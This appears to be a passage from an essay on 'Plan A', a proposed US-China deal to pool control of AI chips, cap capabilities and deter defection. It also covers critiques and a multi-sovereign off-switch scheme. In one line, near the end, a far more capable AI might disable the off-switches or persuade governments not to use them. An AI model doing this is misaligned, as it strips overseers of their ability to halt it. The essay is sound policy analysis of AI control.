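Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would take joint control of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for huge data centers, then move them to sites that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that these steps would account for 98.5% of chips. According to Alexander, it also calculated that a secret project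 with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training models under a shared limit on capability. The US and Chinese governments would raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The AIs would stay in guarded data centers, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries.

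In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says Plan A should also prevent monopolies. Developers would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers, so other companies could catch up. Outsiders could also check whether a developer or a president had given an AI hidden loyalties. In the toy model of growth and copying, the plan would make copying faster and weaken the advantage of being ahead. This is the most direct attempt among these designs to keep plurality stable.

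Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and as a last resort could destroy the other's newer data centers. Chips would work only while they kept receiving codes from the rival country, much as Buterin's chips would need weekly signatures from international bodies. The United States might also build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its new ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war.

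Power would therefore rest mainly with two governments, which together could dominate everyone else even though neither could easily dominate the other. In one of the AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises, developers had solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. One exercise is weak evidence of how likely this is, but it shows that a balance between two governments doesn't protect people if the two cooperate.

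*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that the two governments could read most of what people ask their AIs. It says that under Plan A, at most 100,000 chips would come with a guarantee that companies keep no user data, while up to 100 billion would have no such guarantee. The plan would also ban more advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid inspection by running their own. One of Plan A's writers replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with far more private use. Those changes would make the plan more compatible with plurality, but unmonitored chips would also be easier to misuse.

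The critique mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company starts developing AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe and American regulators don't, so the two leaders threaten each other until they agree on a ban. Governments would want to know the rules for such disputes before letting a rival switch off much of their economy. Plan A offers no better procedure, but says even this loose bargaining would be better than an uncontrolled race.

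Kokotajlo also respects a simpler option, shutting down frontier development everywhere. It would prevent much of the social upheaval that Plan A would bring, and he might prefer it if he expected international deals to last for decades. Alexander gives reasons to doubt that they would. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. If a halt ended after five years, alignment research might not have advanced much.

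### What if someone breaks the deal?

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that breaking Plan A becomes more dangerous the longer the deal lasts. The deal would hold back software but let companies keep building data centers, so the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

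The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent this, but it might not be credible. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Here, fear of retaliation would also discourage a country from punishing a defector. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed American data centers, the United States would destroy China's. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. China would expect the same in return.

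Suppose that in this exchange China would lose 60% of what it values, and that it would lose everything if the American project went wrong or conquered it. It should then punish the defection only if it thought the chance of losing everything was above 60%. An American president who persuaded Beijing that the chance was only 30% could go ahead. Experts would also argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch, as the critique of Plan A points out. A delay of a few days might be too long.

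Kokotajlo agrees that one country might defect, betting that the others wouldn't carry out their threat. He wants destruction to be painful enough that nobody uses it in a quarrel over tariffs, but he thinks countries would use it if they were frightened enough. Even if they didn't, they would have had several years to study alignment and examine the defector's safety claims. This defense is fair if the alternative to Plan A is a race that probably ends in disaster. It is weaker if an intelligence explosion would otherwise have been slow, because Plan A might then cause the fast one it was meant to prevent.

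A third power makes a deal harder to enforce. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centers within reach of China and the rest within reach of the United States, neither country could shut down all of them alone. Europe and China could then break the deal together. Keeping more AI powers roughly equal makes it less likely that one dominates, but it also creates more possible alliances that could break the deal.

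Davidson suggests reversing the plan at first by banning new data centers and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, developers would need time to build more computers, so the race would be slower. Kokotajlo thinks this is reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Secret projects could also copy better software more easily than a data center full of chips.

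Davidson also mentions having very reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would give an AI the final power of enforcement, and a false alarm could destroy much of the economy before anyone could intervene.

Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. He now thinks the United States should begin with its own companies, for instance by making them use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. China might catch up a little, but he expects it to slow too, because much of its progress comes from copying American advances.

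### Pooling the computers but sharing the switches

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a proposal from 2026, combines a central project with outside powers to stop it. An international organization would gather most of the world's frontier computing at a few monitored sites and develop AI there. If a member broke the rules, the organization could cut off that member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Once the situation was stable, countries would regain control of more computers for approved uses.

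Member countries would hold their own off-switches, and a minority of perhaps 30% could use them together to halt the project, even if the organization and most other members objected. As a last resort, a country with suitable weapons could attack the sites, which would be far from cities. This arrangement would separate the power to build AI from the power to stop it more clearly than MAGIC would.

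The number of countries needed to press the switch matters a great deal. Suppose five countries hold it, and each independently has a 5% chance of wanting to stop a safe project and a 30% chance of failing to act against a dangerous one.

| Countries that must act | Chance of stopping a safe project | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.2% |
| Any two | 2% | 3% |
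| Any three | 0.1% | 16% |
| All five | Almost 0% | 83% |

In this example, letting a fairly small minority of countries switch off the central AI works best, because it guards against both one reckless government and a majority that doesn't want to act. But countries are unlikely to decide independently. If they all depend on the central AI for medicine, food and defense, the fear of losing it could deter all of them at the same time. A minority could also threaten to switch everything off to get its way on an unrelated matter.

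The organization would still be the dominant AI power, restrained only as long as the switches worked. An AI far more capable than its overseers might disable the switches or persuade enough governments not to use them. If a country seized a site on its own territory, the others could switch off the chips or bomb them. The threat to do so would be much less convincing against a country with nuclear weapons.

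### Who controls the enforcers?

A commenter on the critique of Plan A objects that the governments carrying out any international deal to limit AI and spread power would prefer a nearly identical deal that limits AI but leaves out the protections for everyone else. For example, the United States and China might keep the inspections that protect them from each other but drop the privacy rules that protect their citizens.

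Plan A answers that governments could abuse AI under the other plans too, and that it at least lets the public and more companies see what governments are doing. But people who see an abuse may still be unable to stop it. Citizens would have more influence if legislatures and courts had to approve major decisions, and if voters secured those rules while governments still needed their work and taxes.

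Countries that host data centers could also have real power. Kokotajlo expects Mongolia and Canada to welcome data centers partly because their governments could seize or destroy the chips. A host could refuse to help if the United States and China tried to divide the world between them. But each host would be one more government that could start a crisis, and the United States and China would both have a strong reason to choose hosts they could control.
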